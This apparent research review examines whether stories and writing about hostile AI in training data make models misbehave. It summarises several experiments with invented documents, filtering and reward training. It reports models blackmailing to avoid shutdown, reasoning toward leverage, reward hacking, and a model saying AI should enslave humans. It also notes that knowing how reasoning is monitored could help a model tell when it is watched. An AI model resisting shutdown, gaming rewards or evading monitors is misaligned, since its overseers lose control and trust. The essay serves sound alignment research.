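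Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is less impressive because the model had trained on situations very similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5, which had also trained on such situations, had a near-zero blackmail rate but still misbehaved more than later models in situations unlike its training.

### Changing what a model reads from the start

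To find out whether text about AI causes misbehaviour, researchers have to change the text and train a model from scratch. Tice and colleagues did this with four models of 6.9 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Each read 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text, in a stage called midtraining. The models differed in what they read about AI:

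- **Ordinary.** This model read the text unaltered.
- **Filtered.** A list of keywords removed most documents about AI, including those about villains such as HAL. It flagged about 9 per cent of the web text.
- **Harmful AI added.** Invented documents about AI systems choosing harmful actions made up about 1 per cent of the text.
- **Good AI added.** Invented documents about AI systems choosing well made up about 1 per cent.

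Tice and colleagues then asked the models 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one harmful answer. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. The invented documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

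The table gives the percentage of harmful answers. The models in the last column had been through post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Model | Questions the documents covered | Held-back questions | Covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Harmful AI added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Good AI added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

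The best evidence that existing writing about AI makes models worse is the difference between the ordinary and filtered models, which was 14 percentage points before post-training and about 6 afterwards. Documents about good AI had a much larger effect, which also appeared on the held-back questions and remained after post-training.

Adding the documents about harmful AI raised harmful answers by only 6 points, to about the level of random guessing, and made no difference on the held-back questions. After post-training, the model trained on these documents gave fewer harmful answers than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away.

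The timing of the harmful documents made a great difference. The rate of harmful answers rose to 67 per cent when Tice and colleagues added the documents only during midtraining, and to 74 per cent when they added them only in a short stage after it. After post-training the rates were still about 42 and 43 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Concentrating harmful documents shortly before post-training can therefore do lasting harm. Science fiction on the web is normally scattered through pretraining, which is closer to the condition in which the harm did not last.

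#### Were stories responsible?

Comparing these four models doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter also removed research papers and news about AI, and the invented documents came in all these forms. Tice and colleagues tested stories separately. They rewrote public-domain fiction to include friendly AI characters, for instance by giving Huckleberry Finn a steadfast AI companion. They also tried 28,872 stories about a virtuous being represented by a new symbol. Both collections worked much less well than the documents about AI systems making difficult choices, though the second helped somewhat when the researchers told the model that it was this being.

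Much of a novel is scenery and plot, so these stories contained far less about how an AI should behave. They were also less like the test questions. Anthropic had better results with far less fiction, but its models were more capable, and its stories drew on a detailed description of good conduct. Either difference could explain the better results.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that much of the main result came from how closely the invented documents matched the questions. The held-back questions partly address this, since no documents covered them, but they had the same two-answer format and involved many of the same dangers. A model that picks the right answer on a test might still behave badly when given access to someone's email. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small to test for that kind of behavior, and they trained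 only one model for each main condition because of the cost.

### OpenAI's attempt to repeat the result

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment on a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers made three versions, training one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AI, another on the same number about harmful AI, and the third on neither. All three then had post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. None had safety training, which could have hidden the effect of the documents.

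The results on Tice and colleagues' questions followed the expected order, with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, the two versions trained on documents mostly behaved alike. When the models worked as agents, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

The blackmail test was a partial exception. The version trained on documents about good AI blackmailed less often than the one trained on documents about harmful AI, as the story hypothesis predicts. But both blackmailed less often than the version trained on neither. Documents about misbehaving AI seem to have made blackmail less likely, which is hard to explain if models simply copy their training data. OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents may have made AI safety more prominent to the model, however the AI in them behaved.

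OpenAI's experiment tested only one collection of documents, and a larger or different one might have had more effect. Anthropic found that its improvements lasted through further training, but it used documents about the constitution and then rewarded harmlessness, while OpenAI used short invented scenarios and then rewarded correct solutions to problems. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence from this and later work as mixed. In one of the studies it reviews, training on constitutional documents helped in several settings but helped less when a model had to resist active pressure.

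Some critics expect the effect to be small in practice. According to AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it would be large only if a model encountered the prophecy in an extremely prominent form and then received little or no training against it. The group writes scenarios about dangerous AI, so it has an interest in the answer, but OpenAI's results mostly support its view. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is more concerned. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), he worries that the problem may become far worse when models begin to see themselves as superhuman AI, because existing text seems to portray such AI much more darkly.

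### Other possible causes

#### Human conduct

People blackmail one another, lie to keep their jobs and fight for their lives, in fiction and in the news. A model could learn all of this from text that never mentions machines. Tice and colleagues' filtered model was trained on very little text about AI and still chose the harmful answer 31 per cent of the time. Some of those answers were probably guesses, and the filter was imperfect, but human examples may well account for others. Kutasov and colleagues themselves say that a model's representation of a character draws heavily on human psychology.

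#### Rewards in training

Jan Betley and his colleagues trained models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write computer code with security flaws. One model then generated text saying that AI should enslave humans and that it wished it could kill people who were dangerous to it (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The extra training consisted of bad code, not stories of revolt, so the idea of enslaving humans probably came from text used in pretraining. The code may have triggered the behaviour.

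*Alignment midtraining for animals* summarises a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers found a similar combination. Models that learned reward hacking also misbehaved in other ways. Standard safety training made them behave well in chats but not when they worked as agents. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers used documents to break the association between reward hacking and bad conduct. The rewards started the problem, but what the models had learned from text affected how far it spread.

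*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) shows the same interaction under tighter control. The experiment used simple artificial tasks, each with an approved and a "misaligned" variant, so the researchers could control how much of each a model saw in pretraining. They then trained the model to use the approved variants, and afterwards trained it to misbehave on a single task. On the hardest task, the misbehaviour spread further to other tasks when the model had seen more of the misaligned variants in pretraining. The spread, measured as a ratio to the change on the task itself, rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37.

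Training a model on better documents may not protect it against bad rewards. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about good AI did not prevent bad behavior from spreading beyond the narrow task on which it was trained, as Betley had observed. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning reward hacking if its training encouraged it, as OpenAI's training did before the attack on Hugging Face.

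#### Reasoning from a goal

A model that is good at planning might also work out blackmail without learning it from stories, like the robot that blocks its off switch so that it can fetch coffee. In one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, the model reasons that its main goal is to serve American interests, that a shutdown would prevent it from doing so, and that the affair gives it leverage. *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic's report on the original tests, says the scenarios were designed to leave models no other way to achieve their goals. Stories may still have made this line of reasoning familiar.

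### The cost of removing warnings

Tice and colleagues advise developers not to rely on filtering stories and warnings about AI out of training data, even if such text makes models worse. Filtering helped much less than adding examples of AI behaving well, and the model trained on filtered data probably knew little about how an AI might do harm. Many of the good examples show an AI considering a harmful action, seeing why it is tempting, and rejecting it, which a model can't learn from text that never mentions the temptation.

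In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter argued that filtering could make reward hacking more dangerous. A model that had never read about reward hacking might cheat less often at first. But when it eventually stumbled on a cheat that earned a reward, it would have no context for understanding what had happened and might be less able to correct itself. One of the researchers agreed that filtering has costs and added that a model ignorant of AI's dangers would be a poor assistant to safety researchers and a poor adviser to governments and the public.

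Narrower filtering may still make sense. Tice and colleagues cite detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model recognise when someone is watching. Developers could leave those descriptions out of the training data and still include *R.U.R.* They also wouldn't need to ask novelists or critics to avoid the subject, since adding good examples works better than removing bad ones.

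### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better test would change stories, human examples and rewards independently. Researchers could prepare four versions of the same pretraining text:

- the original;
- one in which people replace the hostile machines in every story;
- one without human blackmail and betrayal;
- one without hostile machines or human blackmail and betrayal.

Replacing the machines with people would keep the plots and the amount of wrongdoing the same, so any improvement would come from no longer reading that AI behaves this way. The researchers would train a model on each version and then make two copies. One copy would practise tasks on which cheating earns a reward, and the other would practise the same tasks with cheating blocked. All eight models would then receive the same safety training and face the same tests, including blackmail. The main explanations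 predict different results:

| Main cause | Replace hostile machines with people | Remove human blackmail and betrayal | Block rewards for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about AI | Blackmail falls | Little change | Little change |
| Human examples | Little change | Blackmail falls | Little change |
| Rewards in training | Little change | Little change | Blackmail falls |

If two causes reinforce each other, as the research on reward hacking suggests, removing either one would prevent much of the harm. If none of the changes made much difference, the most likely explanation would be that the model was reasoning from a goal. The researchers could check this by repeating the blackmail test without giving the model a goal that being shut down would prevent it from achieving.

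The experiment would be expensive. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor, so four would take 80,000. Models of that size also can't do the office work that the blackmail test requires. Larger models would cost far more, and researchers would need to train each several times to rule out chance. Adding hostile stories to an existing model near the end of pretraining would be cheaper, but it would show what a concentrated dose of such stories can do, not whether the stories already scattered through the web led Claude to blackmail.
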